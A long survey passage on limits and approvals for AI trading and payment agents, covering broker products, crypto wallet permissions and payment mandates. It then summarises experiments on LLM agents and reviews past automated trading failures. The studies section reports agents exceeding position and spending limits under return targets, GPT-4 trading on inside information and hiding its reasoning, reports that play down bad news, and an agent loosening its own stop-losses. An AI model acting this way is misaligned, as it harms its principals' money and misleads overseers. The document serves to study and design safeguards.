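Published accounts of the approval setting differ. Roberts describes it as something customers can opt for, whereas Robinhood's *Put institutional power to work* states that approvals for its in-app agents are on by default. Hammer (2026), in *Robinhood bringt KI-Agenten ins Depot*, also reports that approval is the default, but says customers can switch it off, after which the agent places orders in the background. Switching approval off gives the agent a standing authority it otherwise lacks, and the limit on trade size and the money in the account then become the main constraints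 on what it can do.

Outside agents started with weaker controls. Robinhood's *Trading with your agent* lists one tool that simulates an order and returns warnings, and another that places it. Robinhood's overview warns that an agent can trade without confirmation if the customer has told it to. Finder reports that Robinhood is still introducing approvals for outside agents.

It is also unclear which options an agent may trade. According to Finder, agents cannot place orders that combine several options. Wang and Saxena read the order tool's description and found that the tool allows spreads with a limited loss and selling cash-backed puts. They also noticed that one of Robinhood's help articles describes only buying options. Customers cannot work out their worst-case loss without knowing which description is right, because selling a put can cost them far more than the premium they would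 pay to buy an option.

Customers can stop an agent with one tap, but Robinhood warns that strategies run by AI may move quickly and be "difficult to monitor or stop in real time". Pausing the agent also leaves the customer with whatever it has already bought. These limits will matter more if Robinhood introduces Loops, which would let agents research and trade continuously or on a schedule. Roberts presented Loops as part of the September launch, but Robinhood still marked it as "coming soon" at the end of October.

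### Other brokers

The trading strategies in Public's own app, mentioned earlier, work much like a template. Public also has an interface for outside agents. According to the audit, the software for that interface turns an agent's request into an order and places it at once, with no cap of any kind in the code. A customer who moves from the app to an outside agent therefore loses most of the template.

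Webull's agents can trade more kinds of assets than Robinhood's, including futures and event contracts, which pay out if a stated event happens. Finder suggests that cautious investors consider a tool from SoFi instead, which follows strategies the customer has reviewed in advance and leaves no decisions to a language model. Roberts notes that eToro and Coinbase also let customers connect their own agents through MCP.

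### Permissions in crypto wallets

A crypto wallet is software that holds the secret keys needed to move digital tokens. A blockchain, the shared record of who owns which tokens, can run small programs called smart contracts, which can enforce an agent's permissions. If an agent tries to move more than its permission allows, the contract rejects the transfer, even if an attacker controls the agent.

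The oldest permission of this kind is the token allowance, part of the ERC-20 standard that most tokens on the Ethereum blockchain follow. The owner names a spender, such as an agent, and an amount, say 1,000 tokens. Each transfer reduces the allowance, so it caps the total the agent can move. The standard has no limit on each transfer and no expiry date, so the agent may move all 1,000 tokens at once, or two years later. The agent, not the owner, chooses who receives the tokens.

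Coinbase's Spend Permissions add time limits to this arrangement. The owner sets an allowance for each period and a start and end for the permission. An allowance of 100 tokens a day for 30 days permits at most 3,000 tokens in total. Because the allowance resets at a fixed time, an agent can spend 100 tokens one minute before the reset and another 100 one minute after it, moving 200 tokens in two minutes without breaking the limit. The limit of ten orders a day in the example template would allow the same thing.

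A wallet can also restrict the recipients and the size of each transaction. Coinbase's developer tools, for instance, include policies that cap the value of a transaction and allow only listed addresses. A list of recipients works well for paying a known supplier, but it protects much less in trading, where the recipient is usually an exchange. An agent that may send up to $100 a day, and only to one exchange's smart contract, can still swap $100 of a stablecoin for tokens worth $2, because the amount and the recipient are both permitted.

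The wallet could prevent this by requiring a minimum value in return. But it would need a reliable price for the token the agent receives, and an attacker may be able to manipulate the price of a token that few people trade. The permission would then depend on market data, as the broker's check on a share order does.

These protections also depend on which key the agent holds. The contract binds an agent that has its own restricted key, but an agent with the owner's main key can grant itself a larger allowance. Blockchain transfers are generally final, so withdrawing a permission stops only future transfers.

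### Payment mandates

Robinhood offers a separate virtual credit card for agents that shop for their owners. According to Finovate, the customer can set a monthly limit and delete the card, and the agent does not get access to the main card number. Robinhood (2026) adds that customers can choose to approve each purchase. A $500 monthly limit does not stop the agent from spending all $500 on one bad purchase.

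A payment mandate is a more specific permission, a digital document signed by the customer that states what an agent may buy. In September 2025, Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), a standard for these documents. In its original form, a customer who will not be present for the purchase signs an "intent mandate", which sets conditions such as the price and the time. When the agent finds a suitable offer, a "cart mandate" records the exact items and the price. The merchant and the payment company can then check the purchase against the limits the customer signed, which a valid password alone does not let them do.

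Suppose a customer authorises an agent to buy a pair of headphones for up to $100 from either of two shops within a week. The agent buys a pair for $92 at the first shop. Software can easily confirm that the price, shop and date are within the mandate. But the second shop has no record of this purchase, so the agent could buy another pair there unless the payment company or the wallet records that it has used the mandate. A limit on the total needs a shared record, as it does when one agent copies permissions to others.

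| Condition | Token allowance | Spend Permission | Intent mandate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-action limit | None beyond the remaining total | None beyond the remaining allowance | Maximum price |
| Cumulative cap | One fixed total | A total for each period | Needs a record of earlier purchases |
| Permitted recipients | Any that the spender chooses | The named spender, who can pass the money on | Named merchants |
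| Expiry | None | A set end date | A set expiry date |

The original intent mandate also contains a description of the purchase in ordinary language. If the customer asks for "comfortable headphones for a long flight", software can check the price but not whether the headphones are comfortable. A person or a language model has to judge whether the purchase fits the description, and an attacker can try to mislead the model with a false product page. The signature proves the customer asked for comfortable headphones. This helps in a dispute after the purchase, but it does not make the agent choose well.

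This weakness matters more in trading than in shopping. A customer who authorises $100 for headphones has decided that a decent pair is worth $100 to them, but an investor who authorises an agent to pay up to $48 for a share leaves the agent to judge what the share is worth. The mandate can restrict the price, the broker and the date, but a share bought at $47.90 can meet all three conditions and still be a bad investment.

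## Trading agents under limits, in simulation and in live operation

In a simulated market, researchers can run the same session with and without a limit and compare the results. They can then see which orders agents try to place and how much legitimate trading the limit prevents, neither of which they can learn from product documents.

### Order checks in a simulated market

In *TradeGauntlet*, Nandi, Bose and colleagues (2026) ran 1,680 simulated trading sessions with two language models, Claude Haiku 5.5 and the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5. Each session lasted 12 simulated minutes. Once a minute, the model received the current bids and offers, its open orders, its completed trades and the reasons for any refusals, and replied with new orders.

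In one task, the agent had to buy 40 lots (the simulator's unit of quantity) at low cost. In the other, it acted as a market maker, a trader that offers to buy and sell at the same time and earns the spread between the two prices when both orders go through.

All sessions limited the size of the agent's position. Some had no other checks. In others, a per-order check refused three kinds of order:

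- an order for more than twice the quantity usually available at the best price
- an order that would leave the agent with open orders at three different prices on the same side of the market
- an order that would trade against one of the agent's own open orders

The strictest version also capped the total quantity of the agent's open orders on each side. Separate surveillance software raised an alert if it found a suspicious pattern in the completed session.

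Neither model caused an alert in the buying task. In market making, every alert came from an agent trading with itself. For example, an agent with an open offer to sell at $48.00 might send an order to buy at $48.05, and the market would match the two. The table below gives the market-making results.

| Model and instructions | Sessions with an alert, no order checks | Sessions with an alert, strictest checks | Lots both bought and sold, no order checks | Lots both bought and sold, strictest checks |
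|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku, task only | 2 of 120 | 0 of 120 | 13.3 | 14.0 |
| Haiku, with a reminder about conduct | 1 of 120 | 0 of 120 | 10.9 | 10.5 |
| Sonnet, task only | 10 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 22.9 | 18.1 |
| Sonnet, with a reminder about conduct | 2 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 20.4 | 18.7 |

The zeros result from the design. The check refuses any order that would match one of the agent's own, so the alert cannot occur. Sonnet still sent 16 such orders, and the software refused them. A principal who saw only the absence of alerts might wrongly conclude that the agent had stopped making the mistake.

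The strictest checks reduced Sonnet's two-sided trading by an average of 3.2 lots a session, or about 15%. Most of that reduction probably had nothing to do with the agent trading with itself. Of Sonnet's 89 refused orders, 63 broke the rule on the number of prices and only nine broke the cap on total quantity. A principal who wanted only to prevent self-trading could keep the rule against it, drop the rule on the number of prices, and probably recover much of the lost trade.

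The reminder was a single sentence in the instructions, and its effect depended on the model. It made Sonnet trade with itself much less often, with no detectable drop in trading volume. Haiku rarely traded with itself even without the reminder, and with it traded 2.8 fewer lots per session, with no detectable benefit.

The example template has no rule against such trades. An agent with an open order to buy a share at $48 could offer to sell shares it already holds at $47.90, and both orders would meet every condition. The principal could prevent this by having the software compare each new order with the agent's open ones. More generally, checks on individual orders can miss patterns that appear only across several orders.

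Nandi and colleagues also tested the checks on simple trading programs without a language model, and the results show how much the level of a cap matters. A cap of twice the usual quantity did not reduce the trading of a large market maker, but halving that cap almost stopped it from trading. Neither cap affected a small market maker. Another program lost 31% of its trades under the looser cap with no detectable change in profit. Sonnet's loss of 15% of its trades therefore does not mean it would have earned 15% less.

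The simulated market had one asset and one account under test. Both models came from the same company. In 7 to 8% of sessions, the run was incomplete because the software could not read a reply from the model. The 15% is an estimate for one task under one set of rules, and a principal would have to measure the cost for their own agent.

### Whether agents keep to a limit in their instructions

Separate software enforced the checks in TradeGauntlet, whereas a Robinhood customer can set a list of permitted shares only in the agent's instructions.

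An early experiment gave reason to doubt that models keep to such instructions. In 2023, Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn had GPT-4 act as a trading agent under pressure from a manager to perform. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) recounts that the model made an illegal trade on inside information and then hid its reasoning from the manager. Later tests found that newer models also break rules under pressure. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, 2025) tested 12 models in 40 workplace scenarios with strong performance targets. The models broke ethical, legal or safety rules at rates from 0% to 62.8%, and most had rates of at least 25%. Some models later judged their own actions unethical.

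*When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (Ling, Han and Wang, 2026) reports the most relevant test for a template. Eight models managed a portfolio under a position limit, such as a maximum of 20% of the fund in one high-risk asset. The software recorded each trade and checked it against the limit but did not block it, so the limit held only if the model kept to it. Each decision was tested in three versions. In the first, the agent had a target for returns and nobody suggested breaking the limit. In the second, the user asked for a trade above the limit. In the third, the user's request was proper, but someone else, such as a manager or client, pressed the agent to exceed the limit. The table shows the percentage of trades that broke the limit.

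| Model | Return target only | User asks for a breach | Someone else presses for a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 92 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 6 | 0 | 42 |
| o3-mini | 55 | 0 | 38 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 31 | 0 | 12 |
| Qwen3-Max | 19 | 0 | 17 |
| GLM-5 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94 | 0 | 81 |

No model broke the limit when the user asked it to, but every model did so at least occasionally when it was only pursuing a return. Perhaps being openly asked to break a rule makes a model attend to the rule, while pursuing a target distracts it. Whatever the cause, a principal who tests an agent by asking it to exceed its limit will learn little about whether it would do so unasked.

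Ling and colleagues then ran each agent for 30 consecutive periods, with a memory of earlier periods, and raised the return target every ten periods. No model broke the position limit in the first ten periods. In the second ten, after the target had risen beyond what a permitted trade could achieve, the models broke the limit 87.5% of the time on average, and in the last ten they broke it 84% of the time. GPT-5.4, which broke the limit in only 2% of the single decisions, broke it in every one of the last 20 periods. When the target stayed at its first level, no agent broke the limit, so the rising target caused the change.

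These conditions were harsh, since an agent could meet the later targets only by breaking the rule. But a principal can easily create the same conflict by accident. Under the example template, an instruction to earn $500 a month would require a monthly return of 10% on the $5,000 the agent may hold. The cap on holdings would still apply, but the agent could choose the most volatile shares on the list or inflate its profit forecasts. The principal should therefore set a target that the agent can reach within the template, or set no target.

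The change was also sudden, with most of the models going from no breaches to breaches in at least 90% of decisions as soon as the target rose. A principal who waits for breaches to increase gradually before stepping in would notice only after the agent had broken the limit many times.

The eight models behaved better when writing monthly portfolio reports, playing down bad news in at most 4% of cases. However, the language model that judged the reports tended to miss such wording. Several of the models are small or date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates may not hold for newer ones.

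A cumulative cap is particularly hard to keep when several agents share it. *EAIR* (2026) tested agents that served a simulated customer. Each agent could approve up to $20 in compensation, and together they were allowed to pay no more than $40 a quarter. They broke the cap in 48 of 60 runs, and in 47 of these every payment was within the individual agent's permission. Total payments averaged about $63 under mild pressure to meet service targets and $72 under strong pressure, but the agents met the service target in only 7.3% of cases under both. The agents had access to the cap but did not apply it to the next payment. Software that kept a shared running total and blocked payments above the cap would have prevented this.

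*OpenPM* (2026), a system for testing portfolio agents, turns the risk instructions in a written mandate into binding numerical limits before trading starts. "Conservative" becomes a maximum of 5% of the portfolio in each company, at most 30 companies and 10% in cash. "Balanced" allows 10% in each company, and "aggressive" allows 25%. For a free description such as "a cautious retiree", a language model chooses the numbers once, and software enforces them. If the description is unclear or contradictory, the software flags it and applies the balanced setting. That default is questionable for a template, because a cautious retiree with a badly worded mandate could end up with twice as much in each company as the conservative setting allows. The strictest setting would be safer until the principal clarifies the mandate.

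The number of refused orders is a poor measure of how well an agent understands its limits, because an agent that rarely trades has little chance to break them. This partly explains why some agents in the simulated market of *ReguSim* (2026) had few orders refused.

An agent's explanation of a trade is not reliable evidence either. *CLQT* (Qu and Chen, 2026) compared agents' written analysis with how they then divided money among shares. The allocations systematically departed from the analysis, both in a year-long test on past data and in four weeks of practice trading through a live broker. A principal who approves an escalated order after reading a sensible explanation may therefore be approving a trade that the explanation does not support. The approval request should show the order and its worst-case loss first, and the agent's reasons last.

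### An agent that revised its own rules

Tests of this kind put an agent in a market for a few minutes or a few dozen decisions. In *AllPath*, Zhang (2026) reports on a personal trading agent that ran for seven and a half weeks, from August to October 2026. It traded in a paper account, which is a broker's practice account with live prices but no real money. A second account copied the operator's real holdings but could not place orders.

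AllPath separates deciding on a trade from executing it. A language model writes trading strategies as files of rules, such as "sell everything if the price falls below $170". Ordinary code then compares the rules with live prices every 15 to 60 minutes while the market is open. Each rule has one of three levels of authority. At the first, the code only notifies the operator. At the second, it prepares an order and waits for the operator to confirm it. At the third, the rule is in effect a small template, and the code sends the order automatically if it is within caps on value and daily trades.

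Every night, the model reviews the day and may propose changes to the rules. It cannot change a rule's level of authority or switch a strategy on or off. The code also rejects a proposal if the strategy file has changed since the model read it, so an old proposal cannot overwrite a newer decision.

For the first two and a half weeks, the operator had to approve each proposal from the nightly review before the software applied it. For the next five weeks, the software applied every proposal that passed the code's checks.

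| | With approval | Without approval |
|---|---|---|
| Dates in 2026 | 11 to 27 August | 27 August to 2 October |
| Proposals from the nightly review | 6 | 56 |
| Changes that took effect | 4 | 56 |
| Proposals the operator vetoed | 2 | None |
| Time from proposal to decision | 8.8 hours (median) | About 2 minutes |

Of the 56 automatic changes, 32 affected the paper account and 24 the copy of the operator's holdings.

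The two proposals that the operator vetoed had both passed the code's automatic checks. In each case, a share had risen so far that the agent's planned purchases at lower prices were unlikely to happen, so the agent proposed buying near the current price instead. One proposal would also have raised the cap on the size of the position. The operator believed that the shares of chip companies move in cycles and preferred to wait for a fall. The period was too short to show who was right, but no rule expressed the operator's view, so no automatic check could have applied it. Under the later arrangement, both proposals would have taken effect within minutes.

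During those five weeks, the agent added 19 rules on its own authority, and the operator later removed 11 of them. Those 11 had been in force for a median of eight days and a maximum of 17. They represent fewer than 11 separate disagreements, because four were copies of one rule that the agent had added to four strategies at once and the operator removed together. Zhang also notes that the operator may have removed some rules for other reasons, such as reorganising a strategy. Still, automatic approval saved about nine hours per change but left many unwanted rules in place for a week or more.

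That is a poor exchange, because the nine hours mattered little. The agent proposed its changes after the market had closed, so the operator could often answer before it opened again. The longest wait, 80.7 hours, fell over a weekend. The reason to skip review is that profit disappears during the wait, as the earlier calculation showed, but almost none is lost by delaying a rule that nobody can use until morning. AllPath therefore suggests a sensible division for templates in general, in which the software can act at once within the rules and a person approves changes to them.

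The automatic changes also show how an agent can widen its own permission without changing its level of authority. Some of them moved the price at which the code would sell a falling share, four closer to the market, which reduces the possible loss, and five further away, which increases it. The system's protections treated both kinds of change the same way. A better rule would let the agent tighten a loss limit immediately but require approval to loosen one.

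### Faults that the limits did not catch

The agent's first proposed change corrected a limit that had never worked. In a strategy for Nvidia shares, the agent could add to its position only while the position was below a cap. The rule set the cap at 12, meaning 12% of the account, but the software recorded positions as fractions of the account. Even a position equal to the whole account would have appeared as 1, so the cap could never stop a purchase.

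The nightly review found the error and the operator approved the correction, which clearly supports letting an agent examine its own rules. However, Zhang gives the corrected caps as 0.16 and 0.2, so the revision may also have loosened the original 12% limit. A principal can catch such faults before any trading by testing each limit with an order it should block.

In another incident, the code monitored only active strategies, but all four of the operator's strategies had the status "draft". Their stop-losses, the rules that sell a share once it falls to a set price, were therefore inactive for days, while every page of the system displayed the strategies as normal. The operator found the problem through a manual check. The system now marks any strategy that the code is not monitoring and shows when the code last checked prices.

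In another incident, the broker's reply to an order reported success but gave no order number, and the software recorded the order as sent although it did not exist. This happened with five rules that could each act only once, so all five used up their single chance on trades that never took place. In the example template, the same fault would make the record of holdings wrong, and the software would check later orders against a false total. The operator found this fault too, by reading the trading journal.

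Zhang lists 20 faults and design problems. Six appeared in operation, and a separate reviewer found 13 before release by trying to make new versions of the software fail. One of those 13 would have let the operator's approval of an old proposal undo a tighter stop-loss already in force.

During the automatic period, the software also had a circuit breaker. If the account had fallen by more than a set fraction from its highest value, the software would have required approval for every change again until a person reset the breaker. The breaker never tripped, so the five weeks of operation gave no evidence that it works. It also could not have responded to the 11 rules that the operator later removed, because it measured only losses.

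Zhang reports some of the few approval figures from a trading agent in daily use. The operator approved 11 of the 12 share orders that required confirmation. With so few orders, the true approval rate could be anywhere from about 60% to almost 100%. The operator also approved 53 rule changes that came out of conversations with the agent, and rejected one. These approvals are less informative than they look, because the operator had usually just discussed the change. None of the figures measures how carefully the operator read the requests.

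The operator, whose judgement the study evaluates, is also the paper's first author and interpreted the results. No money was at risk, and a person with savings at stake might review more carefully or panic and intervene too often. The two periods ran one after the other instead of in parallel with random assignment, and the market changed in the meantime. The study can show that a person vetoed changes that code would have let through, but not that either arrangement is safer. Zhang does not report the account's return, since a few weeks of trading could not have shown whether the strategies worked.

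### Thousands of agents with real money

*Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger trial with real money. For 21 days, 3,505 agents traded 12 newly created crypto tokens using their owners' ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain. The agents made about $20 million of trades. Owners could set preferences, write a strategy, pause the agent and withdraw unused ether, but they could not choose individual trades. The company that ran the market also wrote the paper.

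In this system, software outside the model enforced a maximum trade size, a maximum slippage, the list of tokens and the available balance. The agent's key allowed it to swap tokens but not to withdraw money or change its own settings. Other controls were only text in the instructions, including five scales on which the owner set, for example, how often to trade and how much to spend each time.

The enforced limits appear to have worked, in that 99.9% of the trades that passed the checks and went to the blockchain were completed. This figure excludes orders the software refused, and it does not measure whether the completed trades were good ones.

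The limits in the instructions caused more trouble, some of which appeared in tests before the launch. The phrase "allocate up to 33%" was meant as a maximum, but some agents treated it as a target and kept adjusting their holdings to match it. An agent that treated the example template's $5,000 cap on holdings the same way would try to keep $5,000 invested at all times. In another test, the instructions told agents how often they should do nothing at each level of activity. Agents on the most active setting then traded in 8.3% of their turns, while those on the middle setting traded in 10.7%. Removing these frequencies from the instructions restored the intended order.

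In one round of tests, agents also cited rules that did not exist, such as "Rule A", in 57% of their decisions to sell. Barton and colleagues reduced this to 3%, partly by stating in the instructions that earlier decisions were background and not precedent. Moving the statement that each trade costs 2.3% in fees from the eighth paragraph to the first raised the share of agents' written reasoning that mentioned fees from 3% to 74%. A principal who writes a limit into the instructions therefore cannot tell from the wording alone how much weight the model will give it.

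Each trade carried a 2.3% fee, so buying and then selling a token cost about 4.5%. Fees on $20 million of trades came to roughly $460,000. Under the example template's profit threshold, an agent in this market could have bought a token only if it expected the price to rise by almost 6%.

Most owners probably made no profit. The paper's most successful group of active owners was the 87 who set the scales and wrote strategies but never used the chat function, and only 41% of them finished with more than they put in. Owners who gave conditions for selling or changed specific settings made a profit 4.2 times as often as those who simply asked the agent to beat the market. Barton and colleagues did not assign these behaviours at random, so the more precise owners may just have been better investors.

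The trial also provides some of the first real-money evidence of the herding that central banks have warned about. On the third day, 1,544 of the 3,454 active agents bought the same token within an hour. Over the three weeks, at least ten agents sold the same token within ten minutes on 3,878 occasions. The largest of these involved 438 sales, with a median gap of 9.5 seconds. The agents did not communicate, but they all used the same model and saw the same market data, and each purchase made the token look more popular to the next agent.

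Human traders also rush into fashionable tokens, and Barton and colleagues could not separate the effect of the shared model from ordinary speculation. The agents did not all act alike, because their owners had given them different settings and they held different positions. About 93% of trades took place in five-minute periods when some agents bought the token and others sold it. A market of 12 speculative tokens is also very different from the market for large companies' shares, where agents would make up a small part of the trading.

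### What simulation and live operation can each show

Simulation's main strength is that researchers can repeat a situation. Nandi and colleagues could attribute the loss of 3.2 lots to the checks because Sonnet faced the same market with and without them. Ling and colleagues could blame the rising target because the other agents had a fixed one. Live trading days can't be repeated, so Zhang cannot know what the operator would have vetoed in September, and nobody can rerun the hour in which 1,544 agents bought one token.

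Repeated runs matter because chance has a large effect on an agent's results. In *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, two runs of the same model that differed only in their random starting number ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average. On $5,000 of holdings, that is $260, nearly all of the $300 loss cap suggested earlier. A principal who tries one set of limits in June and another in July therefore cannot tell from the profits which set was better.

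However, a simulation is only as realistic as its assumptions. Of the 80 studies that Xia and colleagues examined most closely, only 47 stated what trading costs they assumed, and the same number explained how orders were carried out. In tests on past prices, the model's training data may also cover the test period, so its trades may draw on what actually happened.

Live operation tests the parts that a simulation replaces. According to Zhang, none of the six faults that appeared while AllPath was running would have shown up in a test on past data, because they arose between the agent, the broker and the operator's screens. A simulated broker always returns an order number unless somebody thinks to make it omit one. Live operation is a much weaker test of rare events, since five quiet weeks cannot test a circuit breaker.

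Neither simulated nor live studies have yet tested a complete template. The order checks described in TradeGauntlet, AllPath and the crypto trial limit the size, number or price of orders, or the agent's holdings, but none requires a minimum expected profit. Estimates of how a software-enforced profit threshold would affect a language-model agent therefore still rest largely on calculation.

A principal can turn faults from live operation into simulated tests. Before an agent trades with real money, the principal can test how the software handles a broker's reply without an order number, a cap in the wrong unit and a strategy left in draft, and whether a sudden 20% fall in prices trips the breaker. Each test takes minutes, and the principal can repeat it whenever the software or the model changes.

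## What reports of automated trading losses show

The faults in AllPath cost nothing because the account held no real money. Large losses in real markets are better documented, since regulators and courts can make firms hand over documents and answer questions. Three such cases predate language-model agents: the US "flash crash" of 2010, the loss at the broker Knight Capital in 2012, and a dispute over trades on a Singapore cryptocurrency exchange in 2017. In each, people had decided in advance what a program could do, and the program then traded without further approval. All the programs followed fixed rules, so the cases can show how limits fail, but not how well a language model trades within them.

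### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On 6 May 2010, the asset manager Waddell & Reed used a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini futures, contracts that gain or lose value with the S&P 500 index of large US companies. CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange where these futures trade, describes the sale as a hedge for part of a $75 billion portfolio. If share prices fell, the gain from having sold the futures would offset some of the loss. In *Crash Cart*, Chilton (2010), a commissioner of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US futures regulator, puts the value of the contracts at over $4 billion.

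*Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) is the official investigation report by CFTC and SEC staff. The two commissions expressed no view on its conclusions. The selling program in the report was limited to 75,000 contracts in total and aimed to sell 9% of the number traded over the previous minute. It had no minimum price or minimum duration.

The program's pace was limited to 9% of trading volume, so the limit depended on how much other traders bought and sold. If 20,000 contracts change hands each minute, such a program sells 1,800 a minute and needs about 42 minutes to sell 75,000. If alarmed investors raise the volume to 100,000 a minute, it sells 9,000 a minute and finishes in just over eight minutes. Unlike the cap of 10% of the account suggested earlier, which tightens as the account shrinks, this limit loosens in a panic, when a large sale is likely to do the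 most damage.

Traders were already nervous that day because of bad economic news from Europe, and by mid-afternoon sellers were struggling to find buyers. When the program began to sell, Chilton writes, the markets "went into shock", and traders who exploit price differences soon spread the disruption to other markets. The steepest fall in the E-Mini lasted about three and a half minutes, until an automatic control at the exchange paused trading in the contract for five seconds, which gave people time to enter, change or cancel orders. Prices then recovered. The program kept selling through the fall and the recovery, and completed the sale in about 20 minutes.

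A minimum duration would have slowed the program whatever other traders did. If the sale had to last at least two hours, software could have capped it at 625 contracts a minute, whereas the program averaged about 3,750. A minimum price is less suitable for a hedge. If the program had stopped after a 2% fall, the portfolio would have lost its protection in the conditions the firm feared. A better rule would slow the program after such a fall and alert a person.

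Investigators and market participants disagree about how much of the fall the program caused. CME Group points out that the 75,000 contracts were only 1.3% of the 5.7 million traded that day, and that the program accounted for less than 5% of sales in the steepest three and a half minutes. More than half of the program's selling took place while prices were rising. FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in ‘flash crash’ probe* reports a similar defence from Waddell & Reed, which believed that it was one of 250 firms trading the contract during the sell-off and that the market normally absorbs trades of this size easily.

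The day's total is a poor measure because it includes hours of calmer trading. The 5% figure is more relevant, but it may partly reflect the program's lag. If volume doubles from one minute to the next, a program that sells 9% of the previous minute's volume accounts for only 4.5% of the current minute's.

Total sales also count the same contract every time it changes hands. Suppose traders sold 200,000 contracts during the fall, including 8,000 sold by the program and 170,000 that short-term traders had bought only seconds earlier. The program would then account for 4% of all sales, but about 27% of the 30,000 sales that put lasting pressure on the price.

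CME Group also has an interest in how the crash is explained, because the program traded on its exchange. CME Group (2015) stated that both it and the regulators had concluded that the futures market did not cause the crash. This is hard to reconcile with Chilton's account, in which the shock began with the sale of futures and then spread, although he also wrote that there was "no one culprit". The program probably worsened a fall in an already fragile market, but percentages of trading volume cannot show by how much.

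Waddell & Reed got the hedge it wanted, but the disruption spread to other people's trades, so a cap on the firm's own losses probably would not have stopped the program.

### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital was a US broker that handled about 10% of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012, its order router sent millions of unwanted orders to the market in about 45 minutes, and Knight lost more than $460 million. The SEC's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) sets out these findings, which Knight neither admitted nor denied when it settled.

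The router split customers' orders into smaller ones. For an order to buy 1,000 shares, it might send ten orders of 100 shares each to different exchanges. A counter added up the shares as the exchanges completed these orders, and the router stopped at 1,000. The customer's order was in effect the permission, and the counter enforced its cumulative cap.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2003 | Knight stops using a router function called Power Peg but leaves its code on the servers |
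| 2005 | Knight moves the counter to another part of the router and does not retest Power Peg, which can no longer tell when an order is complete |
| From 27 July 2012 | Knight installs new code in stages, and a technician misses one of the eight servers |
| 1 August, 8:01 a.m. | An internal system begins to email staff about an error, "Power Peg disabled". It sends 97 such emails before the market opens |
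| 9:30 a.m. | The market opens, and the eighth server starts sending orders without counting completed trades |
| The next 45 minutes | Staff remove the new code from the other seven servers, which starts Power Peg there as well |

The new code reused a marker in each order that had once switched on Power Peg. The marker started the new function on the seven updated servers, but it started Power Peg on the eighth.

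The router produced over 4 million trades in 154 stocks from 212 customer orders, or about 19,000 trades per order. The average trade was only about 100 shares, so a per-action limit would have let nearly all of them through.

Knight had limits, but none could stop the router. One kept each order's price within 9.5% of the best market price at the time the router received the order. This would not have blocked a million orders at reasonable prices, and it did not apply to orders that arrived before the market opened, including the 212. Another limited the account that collected unexplained trades to $2 million, but Knight had not connected this limit to any software that could block orders. Some trading groups had position limits, but these did not count open orders. Knight also had automatic shutdowns triggered by losses, but only for certain strategies in one trading group.

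By the end, Knight held about $3.5 billion of 80 stocks and was short about $3.15 billion of 74 others. A cap has to add these figures. Subtracting one from the other, as firms sometimes do to measure their exposure to the whole market, would have shown a position of only about $350 million. The example template avoids this problem by banning short sales, but a template that allows them should cap the total of purchases and short sales.

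Knight's other mistake was to check orders too early. Several of its systems checked orders before they reached the router, but none adequately checked the orders the router sent out. The example template could fail in the same way. If one program approves a $1,920 order and a second program splits it into ten, a fault in the second program could send those ten orders repeatedly. The last check has to come after the last program that can create an order, or the broker has to enforce the cap itself.

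When the market opened, senior staff at Knight saw a large position building up in the account for unexplained trades. Their monitoring screen did not show the account's limits, sent no automatic alerts, and fell behind when trading was heavy. The account also mixed trades from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where the position came from. Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system. Staff searched for the cause while the router continued to trade, and their attempted repair made the problem worse.

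Withdrawing a template should therefore stop new orders first and leave the diagnosis until later. A person who can see a problem but has no clear instruction to stop the software is an unreliable safeguard.

According to the SEC, a second technician checking the installation could have found the missed server, and a retest in 2005 could have revealed that Power Peg no longer counted trades. Staff could also have prevented the loss if Knight had treated the 97 emails as alerts. Each of these measures addresses one step in this chain of mistakes, while a cap on the total position would have limited the loss whatever the cause.

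If the position grew at a steady rate, it passed $2 million in less than a second and $100 million in about 40 seconds. Knight eventually lost about 7% of the combined position, so a firm-wide cap of $100 million might have limited the loss to about $7 million. However, the cap would also have stopped genuine customer orders until somebody found the fault.

Knight had received a warning ten months earlier, in October 2011, when one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data to produce live quotes and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed that system and added an item to a checklist, but did not check whether its other systems could send erroneous orders. In its reviews, Knight listed its existing controls and confirmed that they worked, but did not consider what would happen if the router failed. A principal who tests every limit in a template can likewise overlook one that is missing.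 Knight also paid a $12 million penalty in the SEC's first case under the rule on brokers' access to markets (SEC, 2013).

### B2C2 v Quoine, 19 April 2017

The Singapore case began with a fallback price that a programmer had written in advance. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange where B2C2, an English company, traded as a market maker. Quoine was also a market maker there and, by its technology chief's estimate, accounted for about 98% of market-making trades. The Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020) describes how the two companies' programs and the exchange's rules together produced trades at about 250 times the market rate.

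B2C2's program calculated its prices from the best 20 orders on the exchange, ignoring very small ones. If there were too few orders, it could not calculate prices and would stop. Maxime Boonen, the director who wrote most of the program, wanted it to run continuously, so he gave it a fallback price for selling ether. He first chose a very high number, then lowered it to 50 bitcoin per ether and finally to 10, compared with a usual rate of about 0.04.

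The buyers, the firm Pulsar and Mr Tomita, had borrowed ether from Quoine. The exchange continually checked whether they could repay by simulating the cost of buying back the ether at current prices. If their collateral fell too low, the exchange automatically bought ether for them at the best available price, with no maximum.

This calculation fails when few people are offering to sell. Suppose a trader borrows 10 ether and sells them at the usual rate of 0.04 bitcoin each, for a total of 0.4 bitcoin. Buying them back at that rate would also cost 0.4 bitcoin, so the trader has lost nothing. But if only 4 ether are on offer at 0.04 bitcoin each and the next 6 cost 1 bitcoin each, the simulated cost is 6.16 bitcoin. The exchange records a loss of 5.76 bitcoin, although the rate on other exchanges has not moved.

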